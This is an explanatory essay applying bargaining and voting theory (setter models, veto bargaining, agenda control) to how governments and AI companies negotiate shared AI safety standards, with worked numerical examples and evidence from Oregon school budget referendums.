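# Agenda-setting and first drafts in negotiating shared AI safety standards

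## What does it mean to control an agenda or a first draft?

An AI safety standard is a shared rule about how companies test, secure or release AI models. When governments and companies negotiate such a rule, the agenda setter is the party that decides which questions or proposals the others consider, and in what order. The drafter is the party that writes the text they negotiate from. Either party can shape the agreement even if it has no more votes or money than the others.

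In late 2026 several texts on AI safety compete, and none is the accepted starting point. Nine governments and nine companies signed a voluntary declaration in Paris on 9 November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Google and Meta did sign an accord with the White House, whose signatories promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that those three companies are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. In July, 29 countries signed an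 agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to AI executives while the British government prepared a regulatory coalition for its G20 presidency, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

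### Four separate powers

"Setting the terms" of a negotiation can mean keeping a question off the agenda, writing the first draft, deciding the order of decisions, or choosing the definitions. A party can have one of these powers without the others.

Whoever keeps a question off the agenda preserves the existing situation without having to defend it. President Trump attempted this in November 2026 when he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any global regulation of AI, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He was unusually open about it. More often this power leaves little trace, because there is no rejected draft to examine. It is also limited, since other governments can talk without the United States, as they did in Paris. But the United States and China together hold about 90% of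 the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures Tanner and colleagues take from a United Nations scientific panel. An agreement among the remaining governments therefore reaches most of that capacity only where the companies themselves sign.

A drafter has power because its wording stands unless somebody objects. If the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan writes the first rules on reporting safety incidents, Meta will start by arguing over text its competitors wrote. The parties' existing positions limit this power. Ajey Lele, writing in The Wire before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, argued that delegations arrive with their red lines settled, and that the outcome of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park mirrored positions the participants already held. A drafter still has influence, because two settled positions can be compatible with many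 different agreements, and someone has to propose one of them.

Order matters because each decision narrows the choices that follow. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government would step in further, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, so a later regulator may well start from a text that the three companies have already settled. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 reports that officials had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. If that account, which rests on unnamed sources, is right, the three companies are about to write the first text partly because Meta and Nvidia helped stall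 a different proposal.

After parties agree to a rule, its definitions decide what it covers. In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The two presidents later reached an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as the US Treasury Secretary described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Its scope similarly depends on what counts as "major". Other disputes over words matter less. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump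 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Neither government's account suggests that the name changes the channel's purpose.

### Parties, payoffs and defaults

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of parties, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each party under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the party likes the result, whatever its reasons. For example, a company worried about catastrophe and one worried about its share price can both have payoffs over the same testing rule.

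An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. It isn't necessarily a good outcome. If every developer skips outside testing because its rivals do, and none would gain by being the only one to test, that is an equilibrium even if all of them would prefer that everybody tested.

The default is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. For pre-release testing in the United States, the closest thing to a default is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Tanner and colleagues explain that, under the order, developers may choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and they do not need a licence. A veto party is one whose consent is required for an agreement. It decides whether to accept a final draft by comparing it with the default rather than with its own ideal, so it may accept a text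 it dislikes.

Under a closed rule, the parties can only accept or reject a draft as it stands; under an open rule, they can also amend it. A text can start under an open rule and later come under a closed one. The signatories of the Paris declaration presumably had some chance to change its wording before 9 November. BetaKit describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, but a country that joins now probably faces what amounts to a closed rule.

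### Coordination, division and the mixture

Suppose two developers must each choose between two formats for reporting incidents, and a format is useful only if both choose it. If each developer gets a payoff of 10 when they match on either format and 0 when they don't, the game is one of pure coordination. It has two equilibria in which the formats match, and neither developer prefers one to the other. A first draft helps both developers simply by naming a format.

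In a game of pure division, one party's gain is the other's loss. If the two developers must share a fixed testing bill of $10 million, the other developer must pay every dollar that a draft saves its author.

Now let each developer already use a format of its own, so that switching is costly. The payoffs might be these:

| | B chooses A's format | B chooses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses A's format** | A gets 10, B gets 6 | both get 0 |
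| **A chooses B's format** | both get 0 | A gets 6, B gets 10 |

Both developers would rather match on either format than mismatch, but each prefers its own. If they choose at the same time and cannot communicate, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one in which each picks at random, with a bias towards its own format. Call *p* the probability that A chooses A's format. B is willing to randomise only if its two options have the same expected value, which means 6*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/8. B likewise chooses its own format with probability 5/8. The formats then match only 47% of the time, and each developer's expected value is 3.75, less than the 6 it would get from a sure agreement on its rival's format. A party may therefore have good reason to accept a competitor's draft. A separate question is whether a draft can also become a focal point, an outcome that parties converge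 on because each expects the others to expect it.

Safety standards usually have this mixed character. Developers and governments share an interest in comparable test results, which is why the Paris signatories committed to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. But the burdens fall unevenly, so a developer can want a common standard and still have a great deal to lose from a particular one. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the body planned by the three companies will raise a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models.

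### A scale of strictness

A simplified example of the conflict is a standard for testing AI models before release, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. The positions below are illustrative, with the American arrangement of 2026 somewhere near 10.

| Strictness | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: developers release models without outside testing |
| 10 | Developers may give a government early access if they wish |
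| 40 | Outside evaluators must test each model, but the developer decides on release |
| 70 | Each model must meet fixed safety thresholds before release |
| 100 | Each release needs a government licence after full outside testing |

Each party has an ideal point on the scale and likes an agreement less the further it is from that point. If a party's ideal is *b* and the agreement is *x*, its payoff is −|*x* − *b*|, the negative of the distance between them. The party will accept any draft at least as close to its ideal as the default is.

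Suppose the default is 10, and a developer whose ideal is 40 negotiates with a government whose ideal is 80. The developer will accept anything from 10 to 70, because 70 is as far above its ideal as 10 is below it. The government will accept anything from 10 to 100. Both gain as the standard becomes stricter from 10 to 40, but from 40 to 70 each further point is better for the government and worse for the developer. Every point from 40 to 70 is therefore a possible bargain that they can't change without making one of them worse off, and their preferences alone do not determine which one they choose.

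Real standards have more than one dimension. A text may be strict about cyberattacks and lax about models that act on their own, or require thorough tests from only a handful of companies. Each extra point of strictness also burdens some parties more than others. The scale leaves all of this out to isolate the effect of who drafts and who can refuse.

### What the parties do not know

In the example, both sides know each other's ideals, but actual negotiators don't know each other's intentions or what the others would accept. With AI, they are also unsure about the technology itself.

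Uncertainty about intentions is uncertainty about what a party plans to do with an agreement. A developer may propose a standard of 60 because it fears accidents, or because it can afford the tests and smaller rivals cannot, and the proposal would read the same in either case. The National notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower AI development and has also pushed for tighter controls on chip exports to China. An official in Beijing could believe that both positions come from concern about safety, or could suspect an attempt to preserve an American lead.

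A drafter may not know at what point others would walk away. If the developer's true ideal is 30 rather than 40, it will refuse anything above 50. A government that does not know this might draft a standard of 65 and end up with the default of 10, even though both sides would have preferred 45. The developer cannot easily correct the mistake by announcing its limit, because it would have reason to announce a low limit even if its real one were higher.

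The technology poses a different problem, because nobody knows how much safety a given level of strictness provides. The United Nations panel reported that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel also warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Parties' ideals can therefore change during a negotiation. For example, a developer that wanted 40 in the spring may want 60 after a serious incident. Even if every party revealed its intentions and limits, they still wouldn't know what next year's models will do, so a text has to leave room for revision.

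### Who has to consent

The kind of instrument determines who is a veto party. A voluntary commitment needs consent only from those who sign it, so a company that refuses cannot block it, although a testing pledge without the leading developers may be worth little. A technical standard usually comes from a committee of experts who seek consensus. Companies outside the committee can ignore the standard until a regulator or a large customer requires it.

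A statute needs a majority in the legislature and, in many countries, the signature of a president. The companies it regulates have no vote on it and must obey it. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, generally by signing and then ratifying it at home, and it applies to companies through national law.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation, even in forums where companies participate and even when the result is not legally binding. His evidence runs to the middle of 2025, before three American developers set out to write standards without government oversight. Binding and voluntary instruments already overlapped. The European Union's AI Act is a statute, but developers can show compliance with it through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose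 models, published in July 2025. Lele argued in The Wire that the code gives large companies considerable influence over what compliance means in practice, so developers gained a say in how the statute applies to them, even though it did not require their consent.

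## How much can a drafter gain when the others can only accept or refuse?

Under a closed rule, a drafter can push an agreement to the point where the other party is indifferent between the agreement and no agreement. How far that point is from what the other party wanted depends mainly on the default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for local referendums in the United States, in which officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it.

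Romer and Rosenthal assume that the officials want the largest budget they can get, know what each voter would accept, and put the budget to a single vote. The law sets a default budget that the district spends if the proposal fails, and nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot. A voter says yes whenever the proposal is at least as good for them as the default. The officials therefore look for the largest budget that a majority will accept. A negotiation with one veto party is simpler, because only that party's limit matters.

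### Finding the limit

Let a government that prefers a strictness of 90 draft a standard for testing AI models, and let a developer that prefers 40 be the veto party. With a default of 10, the developer accepts anything from 10 to 70, as in the earlier example. The government likes 70 best within that range, so it proposes 70. (In practice it might write 69, to give the developer a reason to say yes.)

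If a veto party's ideal standard is *v* and the default *q* is below it, the party accepts any standard from *q* to 2*v* − *q*. A drafter whose own ideal is above 2*v* − *q* proposes 2*v* − *q*.

If the developer had held the pen instead, it would have written 40. The government would have accepted, since 40 is much closer to 90 than 10 is. The right to draft is therefore worth 30 points of strictness here, the same as the distance between the developer's ideal and the default. Moving the default changes that value:

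| Default | What the developer accepts | Result if the government drafts | Result if the developer drafts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A worse default makes the drafter stronger. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one first. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement voters will approve, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal also warned about bills then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years. The bills' supporters wanted to cut spending, but an agency that controls the proposal gains from a default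 of zero, at least where most legislators would hate to see the programme close.

By the same arithmetic, voluntary safety pledges can lower the strictest standard a government can negotiate. Suppose developers raise their common practice from 10 to 30 without any agreement. The world is safer if negotiations fail, but the strictest standard the government can now get from this developer falls from 70 to 50. A government that wants a strict standard may therefore prefer to leave the default bad while it negotiates. This calculation assumes the developer's ideal stays at 40. A company that has already hired testers and built the tools may find stricter rules cheaper to meet than before, and if its ideal rises to 50, the limit returns to 70.

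### A drafter who wants little

The drafter could instead be a party that prefers 20, such as an industry body, with a government that prefers 40 as the veto party. The default is still 10, so the government accepts anything from 10 to 70. The industry body therefore proposes its own ideal of 20 and gets it. The government's power to refuse doesn't help, because refusing would leave it with 10.

If the government had drafted, the industry body would have accepted anything up to 30, and the result would have been 30. The choice of drafter changes the result by only 10 points in this case, but that moves the standard from one third to two thirds of the way between the default and the government's ideal. If a drafter prefers something weaker than the default, say 5, this government will refuse it. The drafter can still keep the default in place by proposing nothing, as long as nobody else can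 propose.

Whether drafting makes standards stricter or weaker therefore depends on what the drafter wants. A drafter who wants strict standards can get a reluctant party to accept terms much stricter than it would like. If the drafter wants something close to the default, it will produce a weak text that a more ambitious party still has reason to sign.

### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model on school districts in Oregon, where state law created something close to a natural experiment. Each district needed a referendum to raise more than a default amount, which the law derived from the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. The default therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in many districts it was zero.

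Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted in 1971 on school budgets for the coming year. They modelled each proposal as a function of family income, the cost of extra spending to a typical household, the number of students per family, and the default budget that would apply if voters refused. They estimated that a district could not keep its schools open if its default was below about $211 per student. Proposals averaged $957 per student. Districts with defaults just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than those just above it, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 25% based on the standard error. The model predicts such a gap if officials can use the prospect of closed schools as a threat.

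Above the threshold, a higher default went with somewhat higher proposals, the opposite of what the simplest version of the model implies. Ladha and colleagues had expected that the relationship could go either way once officials are unsure who will vote. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that a drafter gains from a default voters would find intolerable much more strongly than the claim that every small worsening of the default helps the drafter.

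A later change in the law allows a better comparison because the default changed while the districts stayed the same. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that let districts spend at least as many dollars as the previous year if their referendum failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Stevens and Mason (1996) reached a compatible result in *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*. They studied referendums from 1981 to 1986, before the safety net, and concluded that large districts relied on inadequate defaults to extract more spending than the median voter wanted.

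The effect varies. In a study of 544 districts in New York State, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted. Making consent easier to get also changes what drafters ask for. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022) found that when California lowered the share of votes needed to pass school building bonds, officials proposed larger taxes, voters supported them by smaller margins, and approved spending doubled.

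School referendums favour the drafter because thousands of voters cannot jointly write a counterproposal, and the law allows them only to accept or refuse. A government facing a handful of AI developers has neither advantage. The Oregon results therefore show that a drafter can gain from a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but they cannot be used to estimate how large that gain would be in an AI negotiation.

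### When the drafter does not know the limit

Oregon voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts. If officials had known exactly what voters would accept, every proposal should have passed narrowly, so officials were evidently guessing. A drafter of AI standards would also have to guess what the other parties would accept.

Suppose the government still prefers 90 and the default is still 10, but the developer might prefer either 30 or 50. A developer that prefers 30 accepts standards up to 50, and one that prefers 50 accepts standards up to 90. The government knows these limits but not which developer it faces. It loses one unit for every point between the result and 90.

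A draft of 50 passes in either case and leaves the government with a loss of 40 units. A draft of 90 passes with no loss to the government if the developer prefers 50. If the developer prefers 30, it refuses, and the default leaves the government with a loss of 80. If *p* is the probability that the developer prefers 50, the expected loss from proposing 90 is 80(1 − *p*), which is less than 40 only if *p* is above one half. Drafts between 50 and 90 are never the best choice, because a developer who prefers 30 would refuse them too, and one who prefers 50 would accept 90.

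At *p* = 0.6, the government does best by proposing 90, with an expected loss of 32. Four times in ten the developer refuses and both sides are left at 10, although both would have preferred 45. Neither side has made a mistake, because the government took a reasonable gamble and the developer refused a text that was worse for it than no agreement.

The government's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose its loss is the square of the distance, so that large shortfalls count disproportionately. Proposing 90 then makes sense only if *p* exceeds three quarters. A government that dreads the default, perhaps because it fears a catastrophe with untested models, should therefore draft more cautiously than one that would only be disappointed by it, so the most worried party may not write the strictest text.

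A developer whose ideal is 50 benefits when the government is unsure of that ideal. If the government knew it, the government would propose 90, which is no better for the developer than the default. If the government thinks the developer's ideal is more likely to be 30, it proposes 50, which is the developer's actual ideal.

### Threats to refuse

Before the government drafts, the developer could announce what it will refuse. It loses nothing by saying this and isn't bound by it. In the example, the announcement achieves nothing, because a developer at 50 will say whatever a developer at 30 would say to obtain a draft of 50.

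Talk can work when the possible positions are further apart. Suppose the developer's ideal is either 30 or 80. The government drafts 50 if the developer threatens to refuse a strict text and 90 if it signals that it will go along. A developer whose ideal is 80 prefers 90, which is 10 points away, to 50, which is 30 points away. It has no reason to make the threat, so the government can believe the threat when a developer makes it.

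The economist Steven Matthews modelled such veto threats in 1989 for a drafter whose opponent could hold any of a range of positions. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) describes his result as a division of the veto parties into two groups when talk is informative. Those whose ideals are close to the drafter's acquiesce, and the drafter proposes its own ideal. The rest threaten a veto and receive a compromise, which some of them still refuse. The threat reveals roughly where a party stands, but not its exact limit. A negotiator whose parliament must ratify the text can point to that requirement, which supports a threat better than words alone.

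### Offering a menu

Kartik and colleagues ask what a drafter should do if it can offer several texts at once and let the veto party choose. Search committees do this when they put forward more than one candidate, as do legislatures when they authorise an executive to spend up to some amount. An AI standard could let a developer choose between two levels of testing.

Suppose a developer prefers either 30 or 60, with a 0.6 probability that it prefers 60. A single draft of 50 is certain to pass and leaves the government with a loss of 40. A single draft of 90 lowers the expected loss to 32 but has a 40% chance of being refused. If the government instead offers a choice between 30 and 90, a developer at 30 takes 30. A developer at 60 is equally far from both texts, so a slight change, such as lowering the weaker option to 29, makes it choose 90. The government's expected loss falls to about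 24, and the developer accepts one of the texts in either case. If the developer were more likely to prefer 30, a choice between 50 and 70 would be better for the government.

Menus don't always help. When the developer prefers either 30 or 50, a developer at 50 would choose 90 over the weak option only if the weak option were as low as 10, which is already the default. Intermediate pairs of texts average the results of proposing 50 and proposing 90, so the best single draft does just as well.

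With a continuous range of possible ideals, Kartik and colleagues find conditions under which the drafter should let the veto party choose anything between the default and the drafter's own ideal. In the example, the government would let the developer pick any standard from 10 to 90. This is best for the government if lower ideals are always more likely than higher ones across that range. Suppose the government removed the options between 40 and 60. Developers that wanted 40 to 50 would drop to 40, which hurts the government, and those that wanted 50 to 60 would rise to 60, which helps it. If more developers are in the lower half, removing those options hurts the government more than it helps. A drafter in this position gives up most of its advantage because it is so unsure of what the other side will accept.

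Kartik and colleagues study one veto party that picks one result, so their theory also leaves out a problem that menus would create for safety standards. If several developers chose different levels from a menu, their test results would no longer be comparable, and comparability may be much of the reason for having a common standard.

### Second offers

So far a refusal has ended the negotiation, but real drafters usually come back with another text. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) begins with a message from President Obama, who vetoed a bill but promised to sign it if Congress returned it with his concerns addressed. Because Congress could send a revised bill, he had good reason to refuse one that he might have accepted as a final offer.

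In the example with a developer at 30 or 50, a government that cannot promise to stop after one refusal may find that proposing 90 fails even with a developer at 50. If the developer refuses 90 and the government concludes that it faces a developer at 30, its natural next proposal is 50. A developer at 50 that foresees this will refuse 90 and wait for its own ideal. The government must then offer something much closer to 50 from the start. If the developer would lose a tenth of its gain from the agreement by waiting a round, it accepts at most 54 now. The less it would lose by waiting, the closer that figure comes to 50.

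Ronald Coase made a similar argument about monopolists in 1972. Customers who expect a price cut wait to buy, so the seller competes with its own future prices. A drafter can avoid this problem only by convincing the others that it won't return with a better offer, for instance because a legislative session is about to end.

Ali and colleagues show that there can be another way out, which they call leapfrogging. In the earlier example, where the developer prefers either 30 or 60, the government opens with a weak draft of just under 30. A developer at 30 accepts, since it won't get anything better. A developer at 60 refuses if it expects 90 to come next, because 90 is slightly closer to its ideal than the weak draft. The government learns from the refusal that the developer is at 60. It then has no reason to soften its demands, so it proposes 90 until the developer agrees. If neither side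 minds a short delay, the government does about as well as with the menu, without having promised anything.

The trick works only if the veto party has an ideal point. A developer whose ideal point is 60 can find a draft too weak, perhaps because it has already paid for thorough tests and wants its competitors to do the same. The trick would fail in a sale, because buyers always want a lower price and would all accept an opening bargain immediately.

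Under fairly technical conditions, Ali and colleagues prove that a patient drafter can get nearly as much this way as it could by committing to its whole sequence of offers in advance. Their model also allows an outcome in which the drafter opens high and concedes quickly, and the veto party gets close to its ideal unless that ideal is extreme. A drafter that cannot rule out a second offer may therefore lose almost all of its advantage or almost none, depending on what each side expects of the other. Ali and colleagues interpret these expectations as a matter of norms. The model assumes that an accepted text is final, which fits AI standards badly. A developer at 30 would be warier of signing a weak text if it expected the government to reopen it the following year.

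Oregon's officials tried again after defeats, since the law allowed several votes on the same year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had extended their model to such sequences, and the extension implied that officials should plan to propose successively smaller budgets. Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2%. Voters still passed the budget on the second attempt in 25 of the 42. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose as school closures approached, and that some opponents changed their minds. A drafter who repeats the same text can thus succeed if the others come to fear the default more as time passes.

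### Rivals, disputed defaults and the cost of writing

The advantage also depends on who else can write a draft. Romer and Rosenthal compare a single drafter to a monopolist protected by barriers to entry, but they leave open what would happen if others could compete to be the drafter. The strictness scale gives a partial answer. In the earlier example, everyone knows the developer's ideal is 40, the default is 10, and the government prefers 90. If a second government proposes a rival text, the developer can choose whichever it likes better.

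Competition helps the developer most when the two governments want opposite things. If the second government prefers 60, it proposes 60. The first government can't win with anything stricter and doesn't want to win with anything weaker, so the result falls from 70 to 60. If the second government prefers 20, each government would rather move a little closer to the developer's ideal than see the other's text adopted, and they end up at 40.

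Competing texts have this effect only if the same party can choose between them. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris declaration, which is at least consistent with companies picking the text that suits them. But signing one voluntary text rarely prevents a company from signing another, so these texts compete less directly than those in the example.

The default may also be unclear to voters, even when the law sets it to the dollar, as Oregon's did. Districts received state grants averaging about $229 per student whether or not the referendum passed, yet Ladha and colleagues estimate that people voted almost as if the grants did not exist. Voters believed a failed vote would leave their schools much poorer than it really would, so officials obtained larger budgets. A drafter of AI standards has a similar interest in making the absence of an agreement look bad. If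 the developer believes the default is 0 when it is really 10, it will accept 80 instead of 70.

With AI, the default is a forecast of what companies and legislatures will do over several years, and honest parties can disagree about it. Suppose the government expects a default of 10 and drafts a standard of 70, while the developer, whose ideal is 40, expects a default of 30 and will accept nothing above 50. The developer refuses, even though each side knows the other's ideal. A government can also change the default. If it can credibly say it will legislate a standard of 60 should talks fail, the developer will accept 60, and it hardly matters who writes the text.

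Lastly, the veto party might write its own draft. Kartik and colleagues assume that only the drafter can make proposals, but suggest this monopoly could last because a party may know what it wants and still lack the time or expertise to develop a workable proposal. This is plausible for many governments, which would struggle to specify a test for dangerous capabilities without help from the companies that build the models.

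The cost of acquiring that expertise limits how much the drafter can gain. Suppose the developer at 40 could write a complete text of its own at a cost equivalent to 15 points of strictness, and the government would accept that text over a default of 10. The developer will then refuse any draft more than 15 points from its ideal, so the government can get no more than 55. If the cost is 30 points or more, the threat to write an alternative adds nothing and the result is 70 again. The same limit protects a government when an industry body writes the draft. Suppose the government prefers 40 and can write a credible text at a cost equivalent to 5 points. If the industry body would accept that text over having none, it can no longer get its preferred 20 just by offering the government something better than 10.

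## What changes when there are many parties and the draft can be amended?

A drafter who faces a single party with a veto has to satisfy that party. When several parties decide by majority, the drafter can usually get more, because it can choose which parties to satisfy and outvote the rest. The other parties can recover some of that gain if they can amend the draft, and most of it if all of them must consent.

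### Votes that run in a circle

Suppose three governments must choose one of three drafts. One draft concentrates on testing, one on reporting incidents, and one on protecting models from theft.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government 1** | Testing | Reporting | Protection |
| **Government 2** | Reporting | Protection | Testing |
| **Government 3** | Protection | Testing | Reporting |

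Governments 1 and 3 prefer testing to reporting, governments 1 and 2 prefer reporting to protection, and governments 2 and 3 prefer protection to testing. Each draft therefore beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other. In this voting cycle, no draft is the majority's overall choice, and the winner depends on the order of votes.

If the governments vote on two drafts and then vote between the winner and the third, and each votes for whichever of the two drafts it prefers, the last draft to enter always wins. An agenda setter who wants the testing draft starts with a vote between reporting and protection. Reporting wins, and testing then beats it.

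Government 2 might anticipate this. Voting for reporting, its favourite, in the first round leads to testing, its last choice, so it does better to vote for protection, which then wins both rounds. But the setter can respond by pairing testing with protection first and saving reporting for the second round. Government 3 then knows that protection would lose to reporting, which Government 3 likes least, so it votes for testing, and testing wins. The setter can get testing whether or not the others look ahead, as long as it knows which they will do.

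None of this can happen on a single scale of strictness. If the three governments' ideals are 20, 40 and 80, 40 beats every other standard, because at least two governments prefer it to anything weaker and at least two prefer it to anything stricter. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. Once someone proposes it, the order of votes hardly matters.

### McKelvey's theorem

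Most texts settle more than one question, and in those cases a Condorcet winner rarely exists. McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that with two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any text to any other. The exception is when the parties' ideal texts are arranged with perfect symmetry. According to *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, even the slightest departure from that symmetry creates a cycle that covers every possible text.

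Suppose a text sets one level of strictness for testing and another for reporting. Party A's ideal is 40 on testing and 40 on reporting, party B's is 60 and 40, and party C's is 50 and 60. The default is 50 and 47, close to all three. Each party votes for whichever text is nearer to its ideal.

| Vote | Current text (testing, reporting) | Proposal | Who votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 47 | 50, 34 | A and B |
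| 2 | 50, 34 | 30, 44 | A and C |
| 3 | 30, 44 | 74, 66 | B and C |

All three proposals pass, and the result is worse for everyone than the default. A's distance from its ideal rises from 12 points to 43, B's from 12 to 30, and C's from 13 to 25. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the theorem to much more general preferences and confirms that a setter can reach even texts that every voter likes less than another available text.

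The theorem relies on strong assumptions about both the setter and the voters. As Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, the setter must know every voter's preferences, and voters must switch to a new text even when it is barely better for them. They must also vote on each pair of texts without looking ahead, and the setter must be free to make as many proposals as it likes, in any order. If A and B in the example knew the whole list in advance, they would look ahead and see that the second proposal leads to 74 and 66. They would accept the first proposal but refuse the second, and the talks would stop at 50 and 34.

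Even when voters don't look ahead, moving a text towards the centre of the parties' ideals is much easier than moving it away. Feld and colleagues show that when the ideals are close to symmetrical, a setter who wants an extreme result needs a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the possible texts. A chair who tried this in a real negotiation would presumably lose the parties' support well before the end. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the default to the vote last, so the surviving text has to beat it. The setter can then do no better than make the take-it-or-leave-it offer of the one-drafter model, although only a majority has to accept it.

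### A setter who responds to each vote

When voters look ahead, a setter that has to announce its whole list of proposals in advance is fairly weak. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a setter that instead makes each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. A text that passes becomes the new default, and the setter can then propose a replacement. The default after a known final round takes effect. The setter cannot commit in advance to what it will propose later.

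Their example has four texts and three voters. The default is Z, which the setter likes least.

| | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| **Setter** | W, X, Y, Z |
| **Voter 1** | Z, W, X, Y |
| **Voter 2** | X, Y, Z, W |
| **Voter 3** | Y, Z, W, X |

With one round left, the setter proposes its favourite among the texts that a majority prefers to the default, so it can replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W. With three rounds and Z as the initial default, it proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass.

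If voters refuse Y in the first round, Z remains the default with two rounds left, and the final result will be X. If they accept Y, the final result will be W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes. They face the same choice between W and X in the second round, because if they refuse X, it will only come back in the last round. The result is W, although all three voters would rather have kept Z. They cannot keep it because everyone knows from the start that voters 2 and 3 would choose Y over Z in a final vote.

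The setter's power depends on two conditions. First, it must be able to make proposals in real time against the current default, over enough rounds. Second, for every text other than the setter's favourite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call this second condition manipulability. They prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite text from every starting default if and only if manipulability holds. When the number of possible texts is very large, the setter gets a text that differs negligibly from its favourite. If there is a text that the setter and a majority cannot jointly improve on, the process can get stuck there.

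Whether improvements are always available depends mostly on how many issues the text covers. On a single scale, this condition fails because the setter and the majority cannot agree to leave any point between the median voter's ideal and the setter's. With two issues, it fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area between the voters' ideals, as it would for a setter who wanted 74 and 66 in the testing and reporting example. With three or more issues, the condition almost always holds. A setter therefore gains from adding another issue to the text, even if the default on that issue already suits the setter.

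The setter has even more power if the parties can transfer money or anything else of value among themselves. If any party has something to lose, the setter can take a little from it and make everyone else better off. In an AI negotiation, that could mean combining a testing standard with shares of a common testing budget or access to computing power. Three rounds are then enough for the setter to get its favourite text under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The setter doesn't have to transfer anything in the end, because the possibility of transfers is enough.

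Deadlines help the setter too. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which talks can continue indefinitely and the setter has much less power, because voters can always hope to reopen the question. They conclude that a setter would benefit from inventing a reason for a deadline. But they assume that voters know everyone's preferences and can reason correctly through every remaining round. AI negotiators often don't know what the others would accept, so the model shows the most a chair could achieve by controlling the agenda rather than what a typical chair should expect.

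### When the last proposer wins

In the model of Ali and colleagues, one party makes every proposal, including the last. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) instead has different parties propose in turn, again with each accepted text becoming the new default. In this model, when the parties bargain over who gets what, the last proposer has nearly all the power, so an early draft may be worth very little.

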